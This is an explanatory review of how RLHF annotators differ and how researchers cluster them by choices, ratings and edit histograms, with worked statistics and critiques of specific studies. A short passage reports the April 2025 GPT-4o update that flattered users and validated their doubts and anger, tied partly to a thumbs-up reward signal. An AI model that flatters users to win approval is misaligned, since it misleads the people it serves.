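# Grouping human feedback annotators by their behaviour, and what the groups can represent

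## What do annotators contribute, and why sort them into groups?

Human feedback annotators compare, rate or edit a language model's answers, and their feedback becomes training data for an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. Some are paid workers with written instructions, while others are users who press a thumbs-up button or fix a draft before sending it. Annotators differ, sometimes a lot, and some researchers now sort them by which answers they pick, how they use a rating scale, or how often they delete a sentence or add a fact.

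No published study seems to have grouped an assistant's annotators by their edits alone. Most of the evidence on how annotators differ comes from comparisons and ratings, and the rest comes from writers' edits of model text and Wikipedia's edit records. This matters because deleting a paragraph gives a different kind of evidence from choosing between two answers.

### From feedback to a trained assistant

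The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that most later accounts start from. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and trained its GPT-3 model to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's outputs for the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI used the comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted this model to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the imitation-trained version.

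So the contractors' rankings reach the assistant only through the score. The link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here A and B are two answers to the same prompt, P(A preferred to B) is the probability that an annotator picks A, and r(A) and r(B) are the answers' scores. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability. A gap r(A) − r(B) of 0 gives 0.5, a gap of 2 gives about 0.88, and a gap of −2 gives about 0.12. Fitting the model means choosing the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons can determine only the gaps between scores, since adding 10 to every score leaves every probability unchanged.

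The formula has no symbol for the annotator. As Liu and colleagues point out, this assumes that all annotators share the same preference mechanism. A common fix gives each annotator a number β that multiplies the gap, so that the predicted choices of careless annotators are closer to 50/50. But with any positive β, the model still predicts that every annotator leans towards the same answer, so an annotator who prefers the other one looks unreliable. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) similarly criticises most RLHF methods for treating disagreement as noise around one shared objective.

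Some newer methods train the assistant directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but the best known of them, Direct Preference Optimization, still uses the Bradley–Terry formula. Paid annotators also still have a role. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) lists "preference selection" among the jobs it gives to crowd workers.

Feedback also comes in other forms. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a reward signal built from ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. For *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recruited more than 7,000 annotators from over 80 countries. Some wrote a few sentences of criticism on each answer, and a separate pool rewrote the answers to address it. The researchers then trained one model to criticise answers and another to edit them. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*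 (2026) analyses training on edits as preferences, as examples to imitate and as a source of reward. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024) describes a method that infers a written description of what a person likes from their past edits and adds it to the prompt.

### What pooling does to a divided crowd

Suppose 100 annotators see the same two answers, one short and one long. Sixty always choose the short answer and forty always choose the long one. Pool their choices and the short answer wins 60 per cent of the time, so the fitted gap is

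r(short) − r(long) = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41

As a description of one person, this would be someone who mildly favours short answers and picks the long one two times in five. None of the hundred annotators is like that, because each is certain of their preference.

The formula makes sense if the randomness comes from which annotator happens to get the question, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains. Each annotator may then choose with complete consistency. Under this interpretation, 0.41 is a fair summary of the annotators as a whole, but problems arise when developers use it as the target for a single assistant.

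The size of the problem depends on how strongly the assistant is trained to maximise the score. Liu and colleagues consider an assistant that maximises the score under a penalty for drifting from its starting model. In their solution, the probability of each answer is proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/λ), where r is the score and λ is the weight of the penalty. If the starting model produces our two answers equally often, then with λ = 1 the trained assistant gives the short answer 60 per cent of the time, matching the crowd's split. With λ = 0.1 it gives the short answer 98 per cent of the time, and the forty people who always wanted the long one get it about once in sixty tries.

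Pooling feedback discards what Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call hidden context, which is anything that affects the feedback but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator was. They proved that fitting a Bradley–Terry model to pooled data ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average probability of beating the alternatives. This ranking ignores how strongly a person cares about a given choice. In their invented example, a chatbot for college applicants has mostly well-off customers. Most of them would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out of its answers. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but poorer students lose advice they need to pay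 for college.

In practice, a reward model may well score the short answer as a clear winner, with a gap larger than the 0.41 of the ideal case. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models put similar gaps between the scores of two answers whether annotators had split or nobody had rejected the majority's choice. This held even for models trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority vote.

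A 60/40 vote does not show that the crowd is divided. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous forced choices determine only the average leaning on a question. The vote could come from the two firm camps above, or from a hundred waverers who each pick the short answer six times in ten. It could also come from twenty people who firmly want the short answer and eighty who have no view and toss a coin, since half of the eighty would add forty votes to the twenty. A developer should personalise for the firm camps, average out the waverers' noise, and give the coin-tossers a way to say that they don't mind, but cannot tell from anonymous votes which crowd it has. If the same people answer twice, those in the firm camps never contradict themselves, while each waverer does so 48 per cent of the time. Grouping can find lasting differences of preference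 only where there is persistent disagreement, which is disagreement between people that remains when each of them answers the same question again.

Measured agreement rates are low enough to allow for all of this. Ouyang and colleagues report that their contractors agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. They also divided the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6 per cent on the group left out, against 72.4 per cent on the annotators used for training. This is decent evidence that the models had not just memorised particular people's tastes, but much weaker evidence against factions among the annotators. If the five groups were arbitrary, the members of any faction would have been spread across all of them, and the test could not have revealed it.

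### Behaviour, preference and intention

When an annotator deletes the last paragraph of an answer, the log records only that behaviour, not the intention or any preference behind it. A preference is a disposition to choose one kind of output over another. Here it might be for shorter answers, or for answers that don't end by moralising. The intention is what the annotator was trying to achieve with that particular deletion, such as removing a false claim or finishing the task sooner.

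Wang and colleagues found that some of their editors ignored the written criticism and changed whatever they thought needed changing. Those edits shortened the answers by 122 characters on average, while edits of the same answers that followed the criticism lengthened them by about 33. The spread among individual edits was much larger than either average. The researchers guess that deleting takes less work than writing. If they are right, an annotator who makes many deletions may prefer brevity or may want to finish early, and a count of edits will look much the same either way.

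Comparisons have the same gap. OpenAI asked its contractors to infer what the person who wrote each prompt wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the contractors could guess wrong. Each label in that dataset is therefore partly a judgment about what a stranger wanted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference labels more generally as judgments that people make under instructions, time pressure and possible ambiguity.

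A rating may sometimes reflect no preference at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, for cases where one person had rated the identical exchange more than once. One annotator scored a stock reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The researchers examined 44 repeats whose scores differed by at least 15 points and judged that 25 of these inconsistent cases had no real attitude behind them. The problem isn't confined to greetings. When ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), they made the same choice 68 per cent of the time.

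Annotators can also disagree consistently because they interpret an instruction differently. Ghafouri and colleagues imagine annotators who take "helpful" to mean informative, emotionally supportive or actionable. Each could give the same answers every time and still disagree with the others. They would seem to have different tastes when they had actually answered different questions. A clearer instruction would fix this without a separate model for each annotator.

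The preferences people express can also be a poor guide to what serves them, since many people will approve of a compliment even if they didn't come for one. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and began to withdraw it three days later. One of several changes in the update was an added reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI tentatively concluded that such feedback can favour agreeable answers and that this probably amplified the shift.

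### Behavioural clusters and demographic groups

A behavioural cluster is a set of annotators whom an analyst groups together only because their recorded feedback is similar. The analyst describes each annotator by a row of numbers (choices on shared questions, average ratings, counts of each kind of edit), and a clustering algorithm groups the rows that are close together. A demographic group is defined by age, country, income or education, and its members may or may not behave alike.

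Membership in a behavioural group is less stable than membership in a demographic one, such as an age group, because it depends on what the analyst chose to count and which prompts the annotator happened to see. The same annotator might fall into a different cluster if given a different batch of prompts.

The two kinds of group can coincide. In the Pell Grant example, income drives the choices, so grouping people by choice would roughly recover rich and poor. The two kinds can also divide annotators differently. Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether demographic, ideological and psychological traits could predict which annotators gave inconsistent harm ratings, and the traits explained little or none of the variation. They studied consistency rather than taste, in a dataset with 100 annotators, so the result doesn't show that demographics never matter. It does show a difference in behaviour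 that a questionnaire about background would have missed.

Researchers can look for clusters only if they know which labels came from the same person, and many datasets don't preserve this information. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found little suitable data for comparing the judgments of crowdworkers and experts. The widely used HelpSteer2 provides aggregated scores without annotator identities. PRISM keeps each participant's ratings together, but no two participants rate the same item. MultiPref was one dataset that worked, because it preserves two labels from crowdworkers and two from screened experts for each of its 10,461 comparisons.

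### Three purposes that pull apart

People group annotators to check quality, describe disagreement, or personalise models. A grouping that suits one of these purposes can be wrong for another.

Developers use quality checks to find feedback they should not trust. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of its 972 main judgments because of incomplete response pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. Wang and colleagues collected three to five opinions on each answer and kept the three that agreed most, because they had found on inspection that outliers tended to be mistaken. This is reasonable for their purpose, which was to collect clean examples of criticism.

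The same rule, however, removes all disagreement from the labels of the divided crowd, which splits 60/40 in favour of the short answer. The rule keeps the three annotators who agree most out of five drawn at random. With only two answers to choose from, at least three of the five must choose the same one, so the three who are kept are always unanimous. They choose the short answer 68 per cent of the time and the long one 32 per cent. Anyone who wanted to describe the disagreement would need the labels that the quality check discarded.

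Filtering annotators by consistency can also change which content is judged harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of their annotators rated content as less harmful, by about 13 points out of 100. When they removed the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The stricter verdicts may be better, but Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether such filtering improves a reward model. Either way, a step that looks like routine cleaning changed the answer to a question of values. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on whether annotators merely supply evidence or have some authority to decide. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) draws this distinction.

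A grouping must meet more requirements to be useful for personalisation than for either of the other purposes. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, cluster workers who have similar preferences among summaries of Reddit posts and fit a reward model to each cluster. This only helps if the members of a cluster also agree about new prompts and the developer has some way to assign a new person to a cluster. A cluster of annotators who hastily delete text could be very useful to a project manager deciding whose work to check, but an assistant trained on their edits may learn to leave things out even for users who didn't ask for less.

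## What does an edit histogram record, and what does it leave out?

An edit histogram counts one annotator's edits by kind, such as 40 deletions, 40 rewordings and 10 added facts. An analyst needs one histogram per person to cluster annotators by how they edit. Each histogram is built from pairs of texts, the model's answer and the annotator's edited version, in five steps that each lose information.

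### From two texts to a row of numbers

Suppose a model writes, "The bridge opened in 1932. It is a beloved icon. Tickets cost $10." An annotator changes this to "Tickets cost $12. The bridge opened in March 1932." Most people would see four edits. The annotator moved the sentence about tickets to the front, corrected the price, deleted the sentence about the icon and added a month.

Software first has to align the two texts, matching parts of one to the corresponding parts of the other. A common method finds the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the first text into the second. None of these operations moves a block of text, so when the annotator moves the ticket sentence, the histogram will probably count a deletion at the end and an addition at the start. Alignment also uses only the original and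 finished texts, so it misses the order in which the annotator worked and any change they made and then undid.

Devatine and Abraham (2024), in *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, propose a distance that handles moves better:

d(S → T) = LZ(S | T) − LZ(S)

Here S is the model's text, T is the edited text, and S | T is the two joined with a separator. LZ is the number of pieces that the Lempel–Ziv 77 compression algorithm cuts a text into when each new piece is the longest stretch that has appeared earlier. A moved paragraph has already appeared in S, so it adds only about one piece, however long it is. This is a better measure of how much someone changed, but a single number can't show what kinds of change they made.

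The next step is to split the difference into separate edits. This is hard because a rewritten paragraph could count as one edit or a dozen. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied clinicians' edits to medical notes drafted by a model. They defined an atomic edit as the smallest change that comes from a single intention of the clinician, and used GPT-4o to identify them. The number of edits therefore depends on GPT-4o's guess about what the clinician intended.

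An edit histogram records each edit's category but not its content. Changing $10 to $12 and changing it to $1,000 both count as a corrected fact, even if only one of them is correct. Some categories are also hard to apply consistently. *Dancing Between Success and Failure* (2023) reports annotators' agreement on the edits in simplified texts, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.75 for deletions and 0.53 for plain paraphrases, but 0.15 for substitutions that add information and 0.12 for reorderings. Annotators often disagreed about whether the new words contained new information, so a histogram's count of deletions is probably more reliable than its count of added facts.

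A fixed rule removes this kind of disagreement but can still be arbitrary. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) call an edit a deletion if it adds no characters or makes the text at least 40 characters shorter. They call it an insertion if it removes no characters or makes the text at least 40 characters longer, and a replacement otherwise. By this rule, swapping a 60-character cliché for 15 characters of plain English is a deletion, but swapping it for 25 characters is a replacement.

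The analyst then counts each annotator's edits in each category, ignoring which answer an edit came from and where in the answer it fell, so someone who trims every opening and someone who trims every conclusion can end up with the same counts. Finally, the analyst divides each count by the annotator's total to get shares that add up to 1, which removes the information about how much the person edited.

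Text that the annotator left alone never enters the tally. They may have liked it, not minded it or not read it.

An edit histogram also leaves out the reason for each edit. Jeong and colleagues estimate that more than 45 per cent of the edited notes in a set of 30,000 patient encounters contained at least one edit that nothing in the model's input supported. For example, the clinician may have known a test result that the model never received. Adding that result reflects what the clinician knew and is little evidence of whether they like longer notes. Deletions can be just as hard to interpret. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* describes clinicians shortening, moving or removing details of patients' social circumstances. The researchers suggest, as one possible interpretation, that the clinicians were giving up completeness to keep the note manageable.

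### Counts, shares and small samples

Imagine three annotators whose edits fall into four categories:

| Annotator | Deletions | Rewordings | Added facts | Formatting changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 10 |

To cluster them, an analyst has to choose a measure of how close two rows are. A common choice is straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. On the raw counts:

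B to C: √(0² + 3² + 3² + 0²) ≈ 4.2

A to B: √(36² + 36² + 9² + 9²) ≈ 52.5

By raw counts, B is closest to C, and it is far from A only because A made ten times as many edits. As shares of each annotator's edits, A and B are both (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1), so the distance between them is 0. C is (0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1), about 0.42 from both.

Whether raw counts or shares are better depends on why the totals differ. If all three annotators edited the same 50 answers, A intervenes far more than B, and only the raw counts show it. If A just worked ten times as long, the total reflects A's hours, and the shares are a fairer comparison. An analyst who knows how many answers each person saw can use the shares and add edits per answer as a separate number.

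A share doesn't show how many edits it is based on. B reworded text in four edits out of ten, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 12 to 74 per cent for B's long-run share. C's one in ten gives an interval from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent, which overlaps a lot with B's. A's 40 out of 100 gives an interval of about 30 to 50 per cent, so we know much more about A than about B, even though their shares are identical.

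B and C can be compared directly by pooling their twenty edits, shuffling them, and dealing ten back to each. Any difference between the two new rows is due to chance. The chi-squared statistic measures the difference by dividing each cell's squared gap from its expected count by that expected count, then adding up the results. It is 3.6 for the real B and C, and about 41 per cent of all possible deals give a value at least that large. Ten edits each are far too few to conclude that B and C edit differently.

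If the shares in the table are the two annotators' true long-run shares, a standard chi-squared test at the 5 per cent level would need about 30 edits from each annotator to detect the difference four times out of five. This assumes that edits are independent, but they tend to come in bunches. An annotator who dislikes bullet points may remove six from one answer, which is closer to one piece of evidence than to six. The test would therefore need more than 30 edits from each annotator, and more still if an analyst compares hundreds of annotators, because some pairs will look different by chance.

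Classification errors can further obscure the difference between B and C. Their rows differ only in the counts of rewordings and added facts, and the annotators in *Dancing Between Success and Failure* had trouble telling when a substitution added information. If a classifier mistakes two of C's four added facts for rewordings, C's row becomes (4, 3, 2, 1). Changing the category of one more edit would make it identical to B's.

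### Why the same habits can produce different histograms

Collecting more edits reduces noise, but it doesn't remove confounds, which are differences in people's circumstances that look like differences between the people. Two annotators with identical habits can have very different histograms because one was editing poems and the other tax advice.

Medical notes show how much the task can affect editing. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians reported spending more effort on corrections and rewriting when their notes involved more complex reasoning and faced more billing and legal scrutiny. An analyst who clustered these clinicians by their edits might find a group of heavy editors and conclude that they shared a taste for precision, when they just worked in the same specialty.

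The quality of the model's text also affects how many edits writers make and what kinds. Chakrabarty and colleagues asked professional writers to edit paragraphs by language models and rate each one out of 10. After adjusting for how harshly each writer rated, they found that paragraphs rated 2 received 10.2 edits on average, while those rated 10 received 2.4. Better paragraphs needed fewer edits for clichés and awkward wording, but about as many for needless exposition and missing detail. A writer who happened to get better drafts would therefore seem to care more about exposition than a writer with the same taste who got worse ones.

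The instructions given to annotators can almost completely determine their edit histograms. For *Decoupling Content and Expression* (2025), a study of detecting AI-generated text, five annotators each revised 50 texts. The researchers told them to swap words for synonyms, alter sentence structure and reorganise paragraphs in equal proportion, and to change more than half of each text. If the annotators complied, all five would have the same histogram, whatever their own editing habits.

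The editing tool also affects which edits people make. Devatine and Abraham analysed an older set of translators' corrections, made with a tool that doesn't directly support moving blocks of text. A translator who likes to reorder paragraphs might have retyped the text or left it where it was.

Pay and time affect which problems people are willing to fix. When Wang and colleagues checked a sample of cases where HelpSteer3's editors had ignored the written criticism, they found that the critics were right much more often than the editors. They think this is probably because editors have to fix any serious problem they admit to, which gives them a reason to keep quiet that critics don't have. An editor in a hurry may therefore make fewer large changes than they think the answer needs.

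Giving every annotator the same answers to edit removes differences in the task and in the models' errors, but not the effects of instructions, tools or pay. Even if these are identical for everyone, people may respond to them differently. For example, a flat fee for each batch rewards speed, and some people need the money more than others do. Any difference that remains is between people, but it could reflect their patience or circumstances rather than their taste.

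### What the edit datasets show about people

Chakrabarty and colleagues have some of the most detailed records of how individuals edit model text. They first asked eight writers to edit 200 paragraphs and describe each problem in their own words, then condensed the roughly 50 labels into seven categories, including clichés, purple prose and awkward word choice. Next, they hired 18 writers with formal training in creative writing to edit 1,057 paragraphs, mostly fiction, by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, which newer models have since replaced. The writers made 8,035 edits and assigned a category to each, choosing "Other" only ten times.

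Overall, 74 per cent of the edits were replacements, 18 per cent were deletions and 8 per cent were insertions, but five writers relied mainly on replacements, while six others used deletions more often. A histogram should show this kind of difference, but Chakrabarty and colleagues describe it without testing it, and most of the writers edited different paragraphs. The source model is probably only a small confound here, since the mix of categories was similar for all three models. Differences between individual paragraphs could still matter, especially for the writers who edited fewer than 30.

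Three of the writers also edited the same 50 paragraphs. One averaged 9.4 edits per paragraph, or 470 in total, and the other two averaged 6.0 and 6.3, or 300 and 315 in total. If edits were independent, chance would typically produce a gap of around 28 between two equally active writers, so edits would have to be very clustered for chance to explain a gap of 170. This is good evidence that the writers differed in how much they edited. An analyst who converts the counts to shares loses this difference.

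The evidence that they differed in the kinds of edits they made is weaker, partly because the labels were inconsistent. Two of the writers selected the same phrase, about numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". One called it a cliché and rewrote it, while the other called it unnecessary exposition and cut it. These different labels would make their histograms less alike, even though both writers objected to the same words. Editors may also disagree more about where to edit than about what to do there. *Towards Automated Document Revision* (2022) had three professional editors revise academic papers by human authors. The editors agreed on which passages to edit only about 30% of the time, but when they edited the same passage, they gave the edit the same label about 80% of the time. A histogram doesn't record which passages each editor chose.

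Devatine and Abraham's own experiment was better designed for comparing people. They hired four accounting experts to correct the same 200 answers, which Claude 3 Sonnet had written to accounting questions in French. Each expert also received a reference text with the correct information. This produced 800 edited answers, each with its editing time. The tasks and the model's errors were the same for all four experts, so a difference between their histograms would be hard to attribute to either.

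The researchers wanted to measure effort, so they pooled the four experts and did not test whether they differed. When they counted the reference text as part of the source, their compression distance had a correlation of 0.81 with editing time, compared with 0.59 for Levenshtein distance. They attribute the gap to experts reusing whole passages from the reference text. For the older translation data, they reported the five translators separately, and the correlation between compression distance and editing time ranged from 0.55 to 0.73. The translators may have worked in different ways, but the researchers did not test the difference here either.

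*Beemo* (Artemova, Lucas and colleagues, 2024) was designed to test detectors of machine-generated text. For it, 25 experienced editors, paid about $20 an hour on average, revised 2,187 answers from ten open models. The guidelines recommended changing between 20 and 40 per cent of each answer, but the editors changed 70 per cent on average. Some said that the limit was hard to follow and that rewriting whole sections could work better. An analyst therefore can't assume that edits reflect the instructions editors were given.

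Beemo provides much less information about individual editors. Artemova and colleagues report the amount of editing for the group as a whole, and each answer has only one expert-edited version. The amount varied a lot between answers, but this could reflect the editors, the models or the tasks, which ranged from summaries to creative writing. The two lead editors checked every submission and suggested improvements, which probably made the team's edits more alike. Editors could skip answers that needed no changes or too many, and the researchers discarded these answers, which would have been useful for telling editors apart. For example, an editor who thought most answers were fine would be hard to recognise from the remaining data.

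Of the four studies, only *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested for differences between people. Participants did writing tasks where personal style matters, such as wedding vows or an apology. Each person wrote two texts unaided and edited drafts by OpenAI's o4-mini for the other tasks, spending at least two minutes on each draft. The analysis covers the 81 people who finished and edited at least one draft. To compare styles, the researchers used a model that turns a text into a list of numbers, trained so that texts by the same author get similar lists.

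Editing moved the drafts towards the participants' own style. The edited drafts were closer to their editor's unaided writing than to other participants', by about 0.56 standard deviations. A permutation test, which shuffles the scores thousands of times to estimate how large a gap chance would produce, found that a gap this large was very unlikely to be chance. This is good evidence that people edit towards their personal style, because just making the drafts sound more human should have moved them about equally towards everyone's writing. The effect was limited, though, as the edited drafts were still more like other people's edited drafts than like their own editor's unaided writing.

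The test compared finished texts, and Baumler and colleagues did not build a histogram for each person. Some of their examples suggest that a histogram would miss much of what is personal. One participant added two sentences to a draft, with a typo and no spaces after the commas. They had also left out the space after all six commas in their unaided writing, which accounted for nearly half of the unspaced commas in all participants' unaided texts. The added sentences raised the draft's similarity to the participant's own style from 0.57 to 0.80, but only to 0.70 when the apparent errors were corrected. A histogram would count this edit as just another addition. Other participants changed "cozy" to "comfortable" or "assistance" to "help", and a histogram would count both as rewordings.

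The payment scheme may also have made participants look more consistent than they usually are. Baumler and colleagues told them they would get a $3 bonus only if their style stayed the same throughout the study, although everyone received it in the end. The condition was meant to discourage careless work, but it also gave participants a reason to keep the style they had started with.

Of the studies on arXiv and PubMed, the one by Jeong and colleagues seems to come closest to clustering an assistant's annotators by edit histogram. However, they cluster the edits, by GPT-4o's descriptions of their purpose, so one clinician's edits can end up in many clusters. Chakrabarty and colleagues have already collected data that could be used to try clustering annotators. At the average rate of 7.6 edits per paragraph, even the writers who edited only 23 paragraphs would have made about 175 edits each,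 far more than B or C. The difficulty is that only 50 of the 1,057 paragraphs have more than one editor. Researchers have grouped Wikipedia editors by their mix of edits, but those editors revise encyclopedia articles, not a model's answers.

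## How are annotators sorted into clusters?

Methods for clustering annotators compare counts of edits, how often people agree, or how well a model predicts each person's choices. Only one of the studies below uses records of people's edits, and it clusters Wikipedia editors. The rest use comparisons between texts, or people's ratings and labels.

### k-means on edit histograms

The simplest method is k-means. Its input is one histogram per annotator and a number of clusters, K, which the analyst chooses. Each cluster has a centre, which is the average histogram of its members. The algorithm tries to make this sum as small as possible:

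Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − μ_c(i)‖²

Here hᵢ is annotator i's histogram, c(i) is annotator i's cluster, μ_c(i) is the centre of that cluster, and ‖ ‖² is the squared straight-line distance. The algorithm starts with K guesses for the centres and assigns each annotator to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its members and repeats both steps until no annotator changes cluster. No step increases the sum, but the algorithm can stop at a grouping that doesn't minimise it, so analysts usually run it from several starting points. Each annotator ends up in exactly one cluster, which is called a hard assignment.

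Clustering on counts can give completely different groups from clustering on shares. For annotators A, B and C from the earlier table, with K set to 2, the best grouping on raw counts puts B with C, for a sum of 9. Putting A with B would give 1,377. On shares, the best grouping puts A with B, for a sum of 0.

k-means would return two clusters here even though chance could easily explain the difference between B and C. It always returns as many clusters as the analyst asked for. The smallest possible sum also never rises as K increases, and it reaches zero when every annotator has their own cluster, so it can't show how many groups there are.

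Another weakness is that k-means treats histograms of ten edits and of a hundred edits as equally reliable. This may not matter much if the groups are real and distinct, because ten edits can be enough to sort people into types that are already known. Suppose half of all annotators have A's long-run shares, the other half have C's, and the algorithm has found the right centres. The centres differ only in their shares of rewordings and added facts, so the algorithm assigns each annotator according to which of the two they made more often. With ten independent edits each, and a coin toss for ties, only about 8 per cent of annotators would land in the wrong cluster.

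The method can group annotators who edited different answers, though differences between their tasks can distort the clusters. In an early use on edit data, Liu and Ram (2009) sorted Wikipedia contributors by their actions on article pages, as Yang, Halfaker and colleagues mention in *Who Did What* (2016).

### Clustering by pairwise agreement

When annotators label the same items, an analyst can compare their labels directly. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Majority Voting* with sentiment, emotion and hate speech labels from 40 datasets in 18 languages. The annotators judged existing texts, many of them social media posts, rather than a model's answers.

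For each pair of annotators, the method takes the texts that both labelled and calculates Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of texts on which two annotators agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80 per cent of texts and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, kappa is 0.6. Subtracting this from 1 gives a distance of 0.4. For texts that can have several emotions at once, Belay and colleagues replace kappa with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of labels both annotators chose divided by the number at least one of them chose.

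K-means then groups the annotators using these distances. Ordinary k-means needs coordinates, so each annotator's coordinates are presumably their distances to all the other annotators. Each annotator ends up in exactly one cluster, and each cluster gets one label per text, normally the majority label among its members.

The method sets the number of clusters to the smallest number of annotators who labelled any one text. For example, 11 people labelled the Nigerian Pidgin sentiment data, with at least three for each text, so the method made three clusters of three, three and five people. The number of clusters has little to do with how many points of view there are. If the project had paid for five labels per text, the same 11 people would have formed five clusters. Belay and colleagues also recommend an odd number of clusters to prevent ties when the clusters vote. That works for two possible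 labels, but three clusters can still split between positive, negative and neutral.

Agreement-based clustering depends heavily on annotators having labelled the same texts. If two annotators share only a few texts, their kappa is very noisy, and if they share none, it can't be computed. Belay and colleagues leave open the problem of how to cluster annotators who share no texts.

One test of the clusters compared training a separate model for each cluster with training a separate model for each annotator. In both cases, the models' predictions were combined by vote to give the final label. Performance was measured by macro-F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms and weights every class equally. The cluster models scored higher on 11 of the 15 datasets in this comparison. The gain was especially large for Nigerian Pidgin sentiment, where the score rose from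 24.0 to 51.4.

Much of this gain may come from having more data per model. One Nigerian Pidgin annotator contributed 7,982 labels and another only 676, and Belay and colleagues acknowledge that annotators with few labels yield weak models. Combining annotators' labels reduces this problem whether or not the annotators share a perspective. The problem remained to some extent here, since one cluster had 9,736 training texts and another had 1,266.

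The test also used the majority vote as the correct answer, so a higher score means the models were better at predicting the majority's view and isn't evidence that the clusters preserved anyone else's. Some of the scores are unreliable because the paper's tables contain conflicting numbers. For instance, the majority-vote baseline for Yorùbá sentiment is 51.9 in one table and 21.9 in another.

### Clustering learned embeddings

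An embedding is a list of numbers that a model learns, here to represent an annotator. The analyst trains a model to predict each choice from the text and the annotator's embedding. Training adjusts the numbers to improve the predictions, so annotators who make similar choices should end up with similar lists. The analyst then groups annotators whose lists are close together.

Annotators can be clustered by their behaviour without information about their age, gender or country. An early example, *Voices in a Crowd* (2024), clustered embeddings that reflected this behaviour. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) counts it among the methods that need annotators to have labelled many of the same items. It also reports that the earlier paper's clusters cut across demographic groups.

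Shashidhar and colleagues tried a version on comparison data. They trained a small language model, GPT-Neo-1.3B, on choices between summaries of Reddit posts, and learned a vector of eight numbers for each of 21 workers. They compared workers by the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

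The researchers highlight seven pairs of workers with similarities above 0.7 or below −0.7, the most extreme being −0.88. But 21 workers make 210 pairs, and seven or eight would be expected to fall beyond those limits if the lists pointed in random directions. When they repeated the experiment with 16 numbers per worker, the highest similarity they highlighted was 0.45, between a different pair. So which workers seemed alike depended partly on how long the researchers chose to make the lists.

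They then used the longer lists to divide the 21 workers into two groups and trained a reward model for each group. The two models picked the preferred summary 53.2 and 52.7 per cent of the time, compared with 52.1 per cent for a model trained on everyone. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the paper reports no error bars, so this is very weak evidence that the groups are meaningful.

### Treating each person as a mixture

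Hard assignment works poorly for people who do several kinds of work. For example, someone might mostly delete text from long answers and mostly reword short ones. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by treating each Wikipedia editor as a mixture of roles.

They adapted latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a method for finding topics in documents. LDA treats a document as a mixture of topics, where each topic makes some words more likely than others. Yang and colleagues replaced documents with editors, topics with roles and words with kinds of edit. The probability that editor i's next edit is of kind e is then

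P(e | i) = Σᵣ θᵢᵣ φᵣₑ

Here θᵢᵣ is role r's share of editor i's work, and φᵣₑ is the probability that an edit made in role r is of kind e. LDA estimates both from the counts alone. For example, a trimming role might consist of 80 per cent deletions and 20 per cent rewordings, and a polishing role of 10 per cent deletions and 90 per cent rewordings. An editor who split their work equally between the two would make 45 per cent deletions and 55 per cent rewordings. k-means might need a third cluster for this editor, but LDA can describe them with the two existing roles.

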